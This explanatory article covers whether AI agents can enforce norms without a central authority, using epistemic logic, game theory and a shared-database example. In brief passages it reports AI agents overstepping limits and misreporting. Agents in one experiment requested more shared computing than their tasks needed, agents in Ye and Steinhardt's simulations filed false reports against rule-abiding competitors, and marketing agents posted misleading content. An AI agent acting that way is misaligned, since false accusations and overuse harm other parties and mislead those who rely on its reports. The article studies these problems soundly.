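# Can AI agents enforce norms together without common knowledge of violations?

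## Norms, sanctions and the levels of shared knowledge

In decentralized norm enforcement, the members of a group punish rule-breaking themselves, without a court, police force or administrator. Social scientists have long studied it among people, and computer scientists study it in multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs that act in a shared environment. Many of those programs are now AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps for a person or company. When agents with different owners meet, no owner controls the others' agents, and their interests often clash. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) give the example of marketing agents that compete for attention on social media and end up posting misleading content.

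To punish a violation, some agent has to notice it, and if the punishment needs several agents, each may also have to know what the others have noticed. A well-known argument concludes that a group without a central enforcer cannot coordinate punishment when each member's observations of violations are private, noisy, or unprovable. The argument relies on *common knowledge*, a concept from epistemic logic (the formal study of knowledge) and game theory (the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another).

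### Norms, violations and sanctions

A **norm** is a rule of conduct that the members of a group expect one another to follow and enforce. These expectations distinguish it from a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to conform to a norm if they believe that others conform and that others think one ought to. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but whether one person does so doesn't depend on whether others do, so the habit is not a norm in this sense. A norm is also not quite the same as a convention, such as driving on the right, where everyone gains by doing what the others do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) reserves the word "norm" for situations in which interests partly conflict and the group backs the pattern of behavior with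 social rewards and punishments.

A **violation** is an act that breaks the norm, whether or not anyone sees it. In their simulations, Ye and Steinhardt distinguish the act from its detection. They have a separate AI model judge from each agent's record whether it broke a rule, then compare that verdict with the other agents' reports.

A **sanction** is a penalty that one agent imposes on another for a violation, such as refusing to deal with it or having it removed. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) calls enforcement "regimented" when agents cannot break the rule and "regulated" when they can but face consequences. Only regulated enforcement involves sanctions, and it needs someone to carry them out. In the paper's small example program, one agent has two seconds to fine another, and if it fails to do so, a further rule calls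 for the first agent to be removed from the system.

**Decentralized enforcement** is sanctioning by the agents themselves, with no authority that decides and punishes for them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes it as agents applying sanctions, rewards or judgments of reputation to their peers according to the compliance they observe. A single party may still write the rule, as long as there is no central punisher. Many arrangements are mixed. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the agents report one another, but the environment carries out the removal, and a removed agent earns nothing afterward.

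### A shared data service

In the running example, five companies share a database, and each has an AI agent that queries it. An agent's requests reach the database only through relays, small servers that the other four companies run. The rule is that no agent may send more than 100 requests a minute in total, because heavier use slows the service for everyone. The database keeps no record of who requested what, and nobody manages the whole system.

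Each agent sees only how quickly its own requests come back and the log of its own company's relay, which lists just the traffic that passed through that relay. The available sanction is for an agent to have its relay refuse the violator's requests. Suppose agent 5 breaks the rule.

The closest experiment to this is in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), where four AI agents each request a share of 100 units of computing capacity. Some agents with the goal of maximizing everyone's welfare reasoned that this goal justified requesting more than their own task needed, and the allocation became less efficient when several did so. Agents can therefore overuse a shared resource without being selfish. But the experiment limits requests mechanically, with a cap of 30 units that agents see in one condition and not in another, so no agent has to punish anyone, whereas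 the data service has no such cap.

### From one agent's knowledge to common knowledge

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) require only that an agent's knowledge depend on its local history, meaning the information it started with and the events it has observed since, and that everything it knows be true. A program can therefore know things in this sense without having a mind or being conscious.

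Several states of group knowledge can be defined in terms of what single agents know. In the table, φ means that agent 5 broke the rule, and "everyone" means the other four agents. We assume for now that the logs are accurate and that all four trust them.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the data service |
|---|---|---|
| $D\varphi$ | Distributed knowledge: anyone who knew all that the members know between them would know φ | Agent 5 sends 50 requests a minute through each of the four relays. No log shows more than 50, but the four together show 200. |
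| $K_i\varphi$ | Agent *i* knows φ | Agent 5 sends 150 a minute through agent 1's relay and nothing elsewhere. Only agent 1 knows. |
| $E\varphi$ | Everyone knows φ (mutual knowledge) | Agent 5 sends 150 a minute through every relay. Each agent knows from its own log and cannot tell what the other logs show. |
| $E^2\varphi$ | Everyone knows that everyone knows φ | Each agent has also received copies of the other three logs, but cannot tell whether the others received theirs. |
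| $C\varphi$ | Common knowledge: $E^k\varphi$ holds for every *k* | The four read the total on one shared screen, and each sees the others reading it. |

The general rule for the middle of the table is $E^{k+1}\varphi = E\,E^k\varphi$, so that each further *E* adds one more "everyone knows that". Common knowledge is the whole infinite series at once:

$$C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \dots$$

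Each state implies the weaker ones, but how much they differ depends on how the agents get their information. Halpern and Moses point out that if a set of processors share one memory, and know only what is in it, any distributed knowledge among them is already common knowledge. The levels are all distinct when each processor has its own memory and a network connects them, as in the data service. For any two neighbouring levels in such a system, some task is possible with the higher but not with the lower.

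The step from mutual to common knowledge matters most here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, though each student may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows that, and so on. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in a 1969 book on convention, and Robert Aumann's definition followed in 1976. Later writers added weaker versions, including common p-belief, which replaces knowledge at each level with belief of probability at least p.

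### The muddy children

Halpern and Moses introduce their hierarchy with a standard puzzle, which shows that saying aloud what everybody already knows can be useful.

In a group of children, *k* have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer simultaneously. They all answer no the first *k* − 1 times, and the muddy children answer yes the *k*th time.

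If only one child is muddy, that child sees no mud on anyone else and says yes to the first question. If two children, Alice and Bob, are muddy, Alice sees mud only on Bob. If she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes to the first question. He said no, so Alice concludes that she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes to the second question. With three muddy children, each sees two others and expects them to say yes to the second question if its own forehead is clean. When they say no, each concludes that it is muddy, and all three say yes to the third question. The same reasoning extends to any number of muddy children.

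Whenever *k* is at least two, every child could see mud before the father spoke. Yet if he had asked his questions without the announcement, no child would ever have answered yes. If no children are muddy, everyone always answers no, since nobody can prove what is false. Without the announcement, a single muddy child sees clean foreheads and hears only noes, exactly as it would if it were clean, so it also keeps answering no. Each child in a muddy pair therefore sees and hears what it would if it were clean and the other child were the only muddy one, so it keeps answering no too. The same reasoning applies to every larger *k*.

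The levels explain what the announcement adds. With two muddy children, everyone already knows the announced fact, **m**, so $E\mathbf{m}$ holds. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. She therefore does not know that Bob knows **m**, and $E^2\mathbf{m}$ fails. In general, with $k$ muddy children, the group begins with $E^{k-1}\mathbf{m}$ and needs $E^k\mathbf{m}$ for the muddy children to work out their own state. The announcement supplies that level and every other level because it is public. It would not have helped if the father had whispered the same sentence to each child, unnoticed by the others. He must also be truthful, and the children must take this for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* add this condition to another version of the puzzle, since otherwise the group gets only common belief.

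Alice can learn the answer to her question from Bob's "no" only after the announcement. The four agents in the data service can be stuck in the position she was in before it. Suppose that each has seen agent 5's flood of requests in its own log, but none has cut agent 5 off. Agent 1 cannot tell whether the others haven't seen the flood or have seen it and are waiting, as agent 1 is.

Clark and Marshall's work on language, which Halpern and Moses take up, describes two ways a group can gain common knowledge. One is belonging to the same community. Licensed drivers, for example, all know what a red light means and can count on one another to know it. The other is being present together when something happens. For computers, the equivalent of community membership is whatever designers build into every machine before it joins the system. This works fairly well for the norm, since five companies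 can give their agents the same usage rule on the first day. But designers cannot build in knowledge of a violation, because it happens later and in one place.

### Private, noisy and unverifiable observations

An agent's evidence of a violation can have three defects. They often arrive together, but any one of them can occur without the others.

An observation is **private** when only the observer sees it. Suppose every request carries the time and a digital signature, a code that only the sender can produce and anyone can check. Agent 1's relay logs 150 signed requests from agent 5 within one minute. The evidence is accurate and agent 1 could prove it to anyone, but agents 2, 3 and 4 do not know it exists.

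An observation is **noisy** when it may be wrong. For example, a shared display might estimate each agent's traffic from a sample of one request in fifty. All the agents read the display, know that all read it, and could show an outsider what it displayed. It reads 130 for agent 5, but agent 5 may have sent only 95 requests and been overcounted because of the sampling. The agents therefore have common knowledge of the reading, but not of a violation.

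An observation is **unverifiable** when the observer cannot prove it to someone who was not there. Suppose all four agents watch agent 5's traffic together on an exact live feed that leaves no recording. They all see the same thing, and none of them has any doubt about it. Then a sixth company, about to open a relay, asks why it should refuse agent 5. The four can offer only their word, and four firms that had agreed to shut out a competitor would say the same thing. Economists who study contracts make a similar distinction. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* separates actions that a party cannot observe from those that nobody can verify to a third party such as a court. False accusations are a real possibility, since some of the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations filed false reports against rule-abiding competitors.

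A *public signal*, such as the noisy display, is evidence about conduct that all agents receive in identical form and know that all receive. Under *private monitoring*, each agent receives its own signal and does not see the others' signals. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) attributes the mathematical difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information. *Verifiable evidence* is evidence that a third party can check without trusting whoever presents it.

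The data service as first described has three defects. Each relay log is private to one company. Slow responses are noisy evidence, because a burst of permitted traffic also slows the database. The logs are also unsigned, so their owners could have edited them.

### The argument in four premises

1. Effective sanctions need several agents to act together.
2. An agent will join a sanction only if it is sure that the others will.
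3. Such certainty requires common knowledge of the violation.
4. Private, noisy or unreliable channels cannot produce common knowledge.

Therefore decentralized enforcement fails without public signals.

Each premise has some support. If agent 1 alone refuses to forward agent 5's requests, agent 5 sends them through the other three relays and loses little. *Normative Modules* (2024), which proposes a design for AI agents that learn norms, treats joint action as central to enforcement because, once third parties are ready to punish, getting agents to cooperate becomes a problem of getting the punishers to coordinate.

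The second premise is that agents have a motive to avoid imposing sanctions alone. *Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two countries that must decide separately whether to impose sanctions on a government that has killed civilians. Neither wants to be the only one. Agent 1 has a similar reason to hesitate, because agent 5 also runs a relay and can refuse agent 1 in return.

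Premise 3 rests on the regress that this hesitation creates. Agent 1 acts only if it is sure that agent 2 will act, and agent 2 acts only if it is sure that agent 1 will. Agent 1 must therefore be sure that agent 2 is sure that agent 1 will act, and so on at every further level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same regress in Thomas Schelling's example of a couple who have lost each other in a department store. In that example, common knowledge of the floor they will both search would be enough to bring them together, whereas Premise 3 makes the stronger claim that common knowledge is necessary. Halpern and Moses give a formal result of this stronger kind for simultaneous actions. When a group acts simultaneously, it becomes common knowledge in the group that it is acting, so a group that cannot attain common knowledge cannot act simultaneously.

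The last premise covers three kinds of channel, for different reasons. Private channels are the case of the whispering father. For unreliable channels, Halpern and Moses prove that no exchange of messages creates common knowledge if delivery is uncertain. This result generalizes the coordinated attack problem, in which two divisions of an army try to agree by messenger on a time to attack.

Noise in perception can prevent common knowledge even of something obvious, as a puzzle by the philosopher Harvey Lederman shows. Bozdag and Roy (2025) retell it in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*. Two game show contestants, in full view of each other, look at a toy sailboat with a 300 cm mast, and each must judge whether the mast is taller than 100 cm. Both can easily see that it is, but eyesight has a margin of error, say 10 cm. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to the first contestant, then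 for all she knows it looks 290 cm tall to the second, who would then have to allow that it looks 280 cm tall to the first. After twenty such steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so the contestants lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. Bozdag and Roy accept this result but hold that the height is still public in a sense they take from Lewis: both contestants have reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, reason to believe that the other has such reason, and so on. On this account, a person can have reason to believe something without ruling out its opposite.

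The same chain arises in the data service if each agent roughly estimates agent 5's traffic on its own, even when every estimate is far above the limit. A figure on a shared screen cannot start the chain, because an agent that reads 130 there knows that the others also read 130. The definition of a public signal therefore requires that all agents receive it in identical form.

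## Which sanctions need several agents to act together

Premise 1 of the argument is that effective sanctions need several agents to act together, and Premise 2 is that an agent joins in only if it is sure the others will too. Whether these premises hold depends on the sanction, particularly on whether it is worth imposing alone.

### Leaving alone and excluding together

The simplest sanction is to stop dealing with the violator. Suppose relay owners in the data service charge a small fee for each request. Agent 1 discovers that agent 5 has broken the limit and suspects it may also read or delay the traffic it carries, so agent 1 moves its own requests to the relays of agents 2, 3 and 4. Agent 1 is safer at once, and agent 5 loses some fees. This decision doesn't depend on what the other agents know or do. Hoffman and colleagues treat it as partner choice, in which a witness can act on its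 own evidence.

If agents 2, 3 and 4 each decide to leave agent 5 at different times, agent 5 ends up with no customers, even though no agent waited for another. Premise 1 therefore confuses how many agents must act before a sanction hurts with whether each agent's reason to act depends on the others. Agents need to know about one another only if their reasons depend on one another.

In a boycott, each participant gives up something valuable to change the violator's behavior. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) model a seller with two regular buyers. For an example that fits their conditions, suppose the price is 100, an honest delivery costs the seller 55, and the seller values next period's money at 90% of today's. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 55. If only that buyer then stays away for a period, the seller loses a profit of 45, worth 40.5 today, so cheating still pays,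 and the buyer has given up a worthwhile purchase without deterring it. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses 81 in today's money and would have done better to deliver.

Exclusion also requires agents to act together when the violator can go elsewhere, as agent 5 can while any relay still accepts its requests. Confrontation requires a group for a different reason, which is that a large group usually faces less risk than one person. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* lists the risks to punishers, including injury, retaliation and the loss of relationships. The number of participants required varies with the sanction. Hugh-Jones and Perroni (2017), in *The logic of costly punishment reversed*, contrast hunter-gatherers, whose whole band must take part in ostracizing an offender, with herding societies, where a few people can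 seize someone's cattle.

When agents report violations to a platform, the platform's operator decides how many reports are needed for a sanction. If the operator acts on one report, a single witness is enough. If it waits for three, a witness who fears retaliation has reason to report only if it expects two others to do so.

A single punisher with enough power can also deter violations. In the *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* experiment, groups in which only one member could punish cooperated as much as groups in which everyone could. Premise 1 is therefore true of boycotts and exclusions that a violator can evade, but not of sanctions in general.

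### The two-witness game

Hoffman and colleagues model sanctions that need more than one agent as a game in which two witnesses decide separately whether to sanction a violator. The table gives one witness's payoff for each combination of choices, using the numbers from their worked example. To apply the game to the data service, suppose that agents 3 and 4 have already cut off agent 5, so only the relays of agents 1 and 2 still accept its requests.

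| Payoff to agent 1 | Choices | What happens in the data service |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 4$ | Both sanction | The database is fast again, but agent 5 retaliates by refusing both agents' requests. |
| $b = 0$ | Agent 1 sanctions alone | Agent 5 retaliates against agent 1 and sends all its traffic through agent 2, so the database stays slow. |
| $c = 2$ | Agent 1 holds back while agent 2 sanctions | All of agent 5's traffic arrives at agent 1's relay and clogs it. |
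| $d = 4$ | Both hold back | The database is slow, but both agents can still use agent 5's relay. |

The game requires that $a > c$ and $d > b$, so a witness does better by sanctioning if it expects the other to sanction, and by holding back if it expects the other to hold back. The outcomes where both sanction and where both hold back are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither witness would gain by changing its choice alone.

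Let *x* be the probability that agent 1 gives to agent 2's sanctioning. On average, agent 1 gets $xa + (1-x)b$ if it sanctions and $xc + (1-x)d$ if it holds back. Sanctioning is better when

$$x(a-c) > (1-x)(d-b).$$

On the left is the gain from joining a sanction, multiplied by the chance that there is one to join. On the right is the loss from acting alone, multiplied by the chance of being alone. Solving for *x* gives the **break-even confidence**, *p*:

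$$x > p = \frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)}.$$

With the numbers in the table, $p = 4/(2+4) = 2/3$. If agent 1 thinks there is a 50% chance that agent 2 will refuse agent 5, sanctioning gives agent 1 an average payoff of 2 and holding back gives 3, so agent 1 holds back. At 70%, sanctioning gives 2.8 and holding back gives 2.6, so agent 1 sanctions.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong, since agent 1 needs to be only two-thirds sure that agent 2 will join. This threshold, *p*, depends on the stakes. If agent 5 could barely retaliate, so that the payoff from acting alone was 3 instead of 0, *p* would fall to 1/3. If retaliation were so severe that the payoff was −14, *p* would be 0.9. It approaches 1 only when the loss from acting alone is much larger than the gain from joining.

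The requirement is harder to meet in larger groups. Suppose all four relays are still open, only a complete shutout works, and the payoffs are the same. Agent 1 must then be two-thirds sure that the other three will *all* refuse. If it thinks each will refuse independently with equal probability, that probability must exceed about 87%.

Agent 2 makes the same calculation about agent 1, so the regress behind Premise 3 remains, but with confidence of *p* instead of certainty. A separate problem is how agents can reach that confidence from noisy evidence, which also affects what kinds of norm they can enforce.

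Even with common knowledge of the violation, both agents need to expect that a violation of this kind leads to sanctions. If they watched on a shared screen as agent 5 broke the rule, both holding back would still be an equilibrium.

### When each agent would rather leave it to others

The condition $a > c$ means that an agent wants to join a sanction once it is confident that the others will. Often this condition fails, and the agent would rather leave the sanction to the others. Suppose that three refusals are enough to bring agent 5's traffic down to the limit. If agent 1 is certain that agents 2, 3 and 4 will refuse, it can stay out and still have a fast database while it keeps using agent 5's relay. Leaving the punishment to others is called *second-order free-riding*, to distinguish it from first-order free-riding, which is overusing the shared resource.

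In the game, *c* has risen above *a*, so no level of confidence will make agent 1 join. The formula for *p* no longer applies. Common knowledge of the violation doesn't help, and may make matters worse if it convinces agent 1 that the others will act without its help.

The two comparisons, *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*, give four possible situations:

| Payoffs | Best choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
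| $a > c$, $d > b$ | Sanction if the other is likely enough to | Refusing agent 5's requests when only a complete shutout works |
| $a > c$, $b > d$ | Sanction in any case | Moving one's own requests off agent 5's relay |
| $c > a$, $b > d$ | Sanction only if the other does not | Reporting a violator to a platform that acts on one report |
| $c > a$, $d > b$ | Never sanction | Refusing agent 5's requests when each refusal helps everyone a little but costs the refuser more |

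People's preferences follow the same four patterns. In two experiments with 4,320 participants, reported in *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions* (Molleman, Kölle and colleagues, 2019), two members of each group of three could pay to reduce the third's earnings. Each of the two stated what they would do if the other punished and if the other did not. Most never punished (79% in the first experiment). Of the 584 people across both experiments who punished in at least one case, 43% did so only if the other did, 32% did so regardless, and 25% did so only if the other did not. The game was played once and punishing always cost money, so a purely selfish player would never have punished. The 43% therefore preferred to punish together without any material reason, and AI agents need not share that preference.

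Agents can avoid second-order free-riding if one of them gains enough from punishing to do it alone. *When Punishment Pays* argues that this is common when the same players meet repeatedly, because the punisher benefits from the better behavior that follows. If one agent can punish more easily than the rest, the others may also leave the job to it without discussion. Diekmann and Przepiorka, in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, suggest that centralized punishment could have originated in such differences in ability.

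#### Punishment that gets cheaper with numbers

*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) offers a solution for cases where anyone punishing alone would lose too much. In its evolutionary model, people form groups of 18 and can gain by cooperating. At the start, anyone willing to punish free-riders gives up some payoff to signal this. They then punish only if enough others have also signaled. When *m* people punish a free-rider together, each loses $k/m^2$, where *k* is the loss from punishing alone. Four punishers therefore lose $k/16$ each and $k/4$ in total.

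Waiting for a quorum protects willing punishers while they are rare, since they lose only the effort of signaling. It also limits second-order free-riding. In a group with exactly the required number of punishers, punishment and the cooperation it sustains would stop if any one of them dropped out. In a group with more than that number, any one punisher would do better to leave the work to the rest. As punishers become very common, fewer groups have exactly the required number, so the punishers' advantage shrinks and the population settles into a mixture of punishers and non-punishers. People who cooperate under threat but never punish can replace the other non-punishers, but they do not drive out the punishers.

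With a quorum of four, groups achieve about two-thirds of the gains that higher quorums make possible. But in the main version of the model, rare punishers spread only if cooperation yields enough, group members are slightly related, and the quorum is small. Signaling must also be burdensome enough that bluffing brings no net gain. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) reports that the result doesn't hold if free-riders can punish too. In the data service, Agent 5 could likewise punish agents that follow the rule by refusing their requests.

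The model's numbers describe foraging bands and do not apply to software, but its point about indispensable punishers does. If a shutout needs all four relays, no agent can leave the work to the others, so second-order free-riding disappears and only the coordination problem remains. If three are enough, the shutout can still work when one agent does not take part, but each agent has a reason to leave the work to the other three.

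#### Punishment at a profit

Hugh-Jones and Perroni point out that punishers can also end up better off if they take the violator's property. Those who don't take part get no share, so $a > c$ again and the group's problem is to agree on a target. In the data service, the agents that shut out agent 5 might divide its share of database capacity.

Agents that profit from punishing together can profit just as well from attacking an agent that has done nothing wrong. Hugh-Jones and Perroni tested this with groups of four people who played 20 rounds. In each round, players decided how much of 50 units to put into a common fund, and then each could target one other player. If enough of them chose the same target, that player lost 50 units and the attackers shared 45. Groups that could not target anyone contributed about 12 units per person on average, against 26 in groups where three attackers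 together could take a player's units.

They then varied the number of attackers required for a seizure. When one was enough, contributions averaged 14 units and groups saw 55 seizures over the 20 rounds. When it took three, contributions averaged 28 and there were 8 seizures. Players who were not the lowest contributors in their group lost their money 65% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second. Requiring three attackers protected these players because the three had to agree on a target, and a low contribution gave them an obvious one. A lone attacker did not need to agree with anyone. A platform that acts on a single report loses that protection unless it checks the report itself.

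#### Punishing those who do not punish

A group can also penalize members who fail to sanction. In *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) tested this with 516 participants in Britain and India. Two players each chose whether to cooperate, and witnesses who had no stake in the outcome could give up one point to take three from a player. Some groups had one witness, some had three, and some had three who could also punish one another after seeing how each had treated the players.

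In Britain, individual witnesses punished a player who exploited a cooperator less often when two other witnesses were present, as second-order free-riding predicts. This drop largely disappeared when witnesses could punish one another. When one witness had punished an exploiter less than another had, the stricter witness paid to punish the more lenient one 55% of the time.

Punishment had a large effect on incentives. Before punishment, a player earned 88 points by exploiting a cooperator and 72 by cooperating with one. The table shows the points left after the British witnesses' punishments.

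| Witnesses | Exploiting a cooperator | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 76 | 70 |
| Three | 66 | 68 |
| Three, able to punish one another | 58 | 64 |

Cooperation was clearly the better reply to a cooperator only in the last case. But players did not cooperate significantly more often in that case, perhaps because they chose only once and could not learn what the witnesses would do. In India, witnesses punished less overall, and exploitation was still profitable even when witnesses could punish one another.

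This remedy requires more information than the original sanction. In the experiment, all three witnesses knew what the players had done and later learned how the others had responded. In the data service, agent 1 may notice that agent 2 is still forwarding agent 5's requests, but agent 2 has failed to enforce the rule only if it knew of the violation. If agent 2's log showed nothing unusual, it would be penalized for ignoring something it could not have known.

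### Common knowledge of the rule and of the breach

Hadfield and Weingast's model of the two buyers deals with both coordination and second-order free-riding. It has no police or courts with power to punish, but it includes an institution, such as a merchant guild or a council of village elders, that says which conduct is wrongful. The buyers need this institution because contracts leave much unclear. For example, one buyer may consider a delivery two days late a breach while the other considers it normal.

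The arrangement starts when the seller makes a bad delivery to buyer A and buyer B sees it. A boycotts the seller and announces that it is applying the guild's rules. B then considers whether those rules would protect its own purchases often enough to make a boycott worthwhile. If so, B joins in the next period. From then on, all three expect a joint boycott after any delivery that breaks the guild's rules, and the seller stops making such deliveries.

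A's first boycott is a counterexample to Premise 2. A accepts a loss and acts alone, without being sure that B will follow, because successful coordination would bring it better deliveries for a long time. The risk is worth taking for an agent that is patient enough.

Once the arrangement is running, each buyer has a reason to boycott even when the other buyer was the victim. If A skipped a boycott, B would conclude that the guild's rules no longer served A's interests and would stop boycotting too. A would then lose its protection. A boycott needs both buyers, so neither can leave it to the other. Hadfield and Weingast deliberately leave out any further punishment for buyers who skip a boycott.

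A later review, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), describes the general task as giving ordinary people a reason to punish and coordinating them through shared standards for what deserves punishment. The institution's rules must be clear enough for everyone to reach the same verdict, and general enough to serve everyone who must take part in the punishment.

The guild gives the buyers common knowledge of how to classify a delivery. They learn of the delivery itself without the guild, because Hadfield and Weingast assume that the seller's performances are "observable to all". Their model therefore separates common knowledge of the *rule* from common knowledge of a particular *breach*.

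Designers can build in the first, as with the data service's usage limit, and can appoint someone to settle unclear points, such as whether automatic retries count. If that person publishes a ruling that they do, every agent will classify a log of 90 new requests and 20 retries as a violation. The built-in rule also leads the agents to expect sanctions for this kind of violation, an expectation that two witnesses at a shared screen would otherwise lack.

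But the boycott also depends on common knowledge of the breach, which designers cannot build in. If only A can see the bad delivery in Hadfield and Weingast's story, B learns that A is boycotting and which rule A cites, but not whether the seller broke it. A may have been cheated, or may be pressing the seller for a lower price, an abuse the model sets aside. The inference that keeps the boycotts going also fails, because when B does not join, A can no longer tell whether B has given up on the rules or never learned of the breach. Hadfield and Weingast expect trouble even when buyers see the same delivery but sometimes classify it differently, since a missed boycott then has more than one explanation.

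They suggest that a stable institution would hold open proceedings where a buyer could present facts only it knew. That could make a breach public after the event. In the data service, agent 1 would have to get its log to the other three agents, and each of them would have to know that the others had received it.

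## Why unreliable messages cannot make a violation common knowledge

If only agent 1 has seen agent 5 break the rule, agent 1 has to tell the others, and networks sometimes lose messages. Premise 3 is that agents can be certain of one another's sanctions only if they have common knowledge of the violation. Premise 4 is that unreliable channels cannot produce common knowledge. The formal argument for both premises comes from the coordinated attack problem of the 1970s. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

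### Two agents and a joint cut-off

In the original story, two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

The data service can face the same problem. Suppose, as in the two-witness game, that only agents 1 and 2 still accept agent 5's requests, and that they must cut it off at the same moment. The violation appears only in agent 1's log. The network between them sometimes loses a message without notifying the sender. Each agent follows a fixed program, and if no messages arrive, neither cuts agent 5 off.

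Agent 1 sends a message proposing a cut-off at noon, and it arrives. Agent 2 won't act without the message, and agent 1 doesn't know that it arrived, so agent 1 waits for a reply. Agent 2 sends one, which also arrives. But agent 2 knows that agent 1 won't act without the reply, and can't tell whether agent 1 has it, so agent 2 waits for a confirmation. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the latest one can't tell whether it arrived.

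A cleverer exchange might seem to avoid this, but Halpern and Moses rule that out with a proof by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the cut-off:

1. If no messages arrive, agent 2 has not heard of the plan, so there is no joint cut-off.
2. Suppose that *k* delivered messages are never enough, but that some scheme works with *k* + 1. The sender of the last message acts without knowing whether it arrived, so it would also act if the network had lost it. The scheme guarantees that the agents act together, so the receiver must act without the last message too. Then *k* messages were enough after all, which contradicts the assumption.

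Therefore, no number of messages is enough to make the violation common knowledge. Every message in the story arrived, so the possibility of loss alone prevents the agents from acting.

### From joint action to common knowledge

Halpern and Moses derive the same conclusion from a more general result about knowledge. They start from the result that supports Premise 3, that a guaranteed joint action is always common knowledge among those who take it. To prove it, let ψ mean that both agents are cutting agent 5 off. Agent 1's program responds only to what agent 1 has observed, so agent 1 is also cutting agent 5 off in every situation that it can't distinguish from the actual one. The scheme never lets one agent act alone, so agent 2 is acting in all those situations as well. Agent 1 therefore knows ψ, and by the same reasoning so does agent 2:

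$$\psi \rightarrow E\psi.$$

Because this holds in every situation the agents consider possible, everyone also knows that everyone knows ψ, and so on at every level. So whenever ψ is true, it is common knowledge ($C\psi$).

The result is about common knowledge of the *joint action*, but Premise 3 is about common knowledge of the *violation*. The premise follows if the agents are also certain never to cut off an innocent agent, because common knowledge that they are acting then gives them common knowledge that agent 5 broke the rule. It does not follow for agents that accept occasional mistaken sanctions.

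Messages cannot give the agents common knowledge, because each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge and common knowledge has infinitely many. When agent 1's first message arrives, agent 2 knows that agent 5 broke the rule (φ). When the reply arrives, agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows φ. When the next message arrives, agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows φ. The muddy children needed only a finite number of levels to work out their own state, but no finite number is enough to guarantee simultaneous action.

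The theorem covers any system in which communication is "not guaranteed", by which Halpern and Moses mean two things. First, it is always possible that no further messages will arrive. Second, an agent that has received nothing for some time must consider it possible that no other agent has received anything during that time.

The theorem is that the facts that are common knowledge at any given time are exactly those that would be common knowledge at that time if the starting point and clock readings were the same but no messages had arrived. The proof removes messages one at a time, beginning with the last to arrive. Some agent other than the receiver can't tell whether that message arrived, so removing it leaves that agent's observations unchanged. The group's common knowledge is then unchanged too, because when a fact is common knowledge in a group, every member knows that it is, so any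 one member's observations settle whether the group has common knowledge. The same argument applies to each earlier message until none remain.

Some facts become common knowledge without any messages. If all agents can read one perfectly accurate clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Designers could therefore program agents 1 and 2 to cut agent 5 off at the same moment, at five every day, but they would do so whether or not agent 5 had broken the rule.

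### Messages that always arrive, but at uncertain times

Even if the network never loses a message, uncertainty about delivery times is a second obstacle to common knowledge. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with two processors, R2 and D2. Suppose that in the data service, every message from agent 1 reaches agent 2 either instantly or after exactly one second, and that both agents know this. At noon, agent 1 reports the violation without saying when it sent the report.

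Agent 2 knows of the report as soon as it arrives. Agent 1 can't be sure of this until 12:00:01, since delivery may have taken a full second. Agent 2 knows that agent 1 has to wait, but as far as it can tell, the report may have arrived instantly. Agent 2 must therefore wait one second after receiving the report to be sure that agent 1's wait is over. If delivery took a full second, agent 2's own wait ends at 12:00:02, so agent 1 can't be sure before then that it has ended. Each further level of "agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows" takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it.

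Delay alone does not prevent common knowledge. If delivery always took exactly one second, the report would be common knowledge at 12:00:01. It would also be common knowledge at that time if both agents could read the same clock and agent 1 marked the report as sent at noon.

Under such conditions, engineers can use common knowledge to design systems. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (van der Meyden, 2025) studies agents that work in synchronized rounds and must all announce the same decision in the same round, although some may crash or fail to send messages. One application is coordinating the moving parts of an aircraft. A form of common belief among the working agents determines when they can decide. Faults alone therefore don't make simultaneous agreement impossible.

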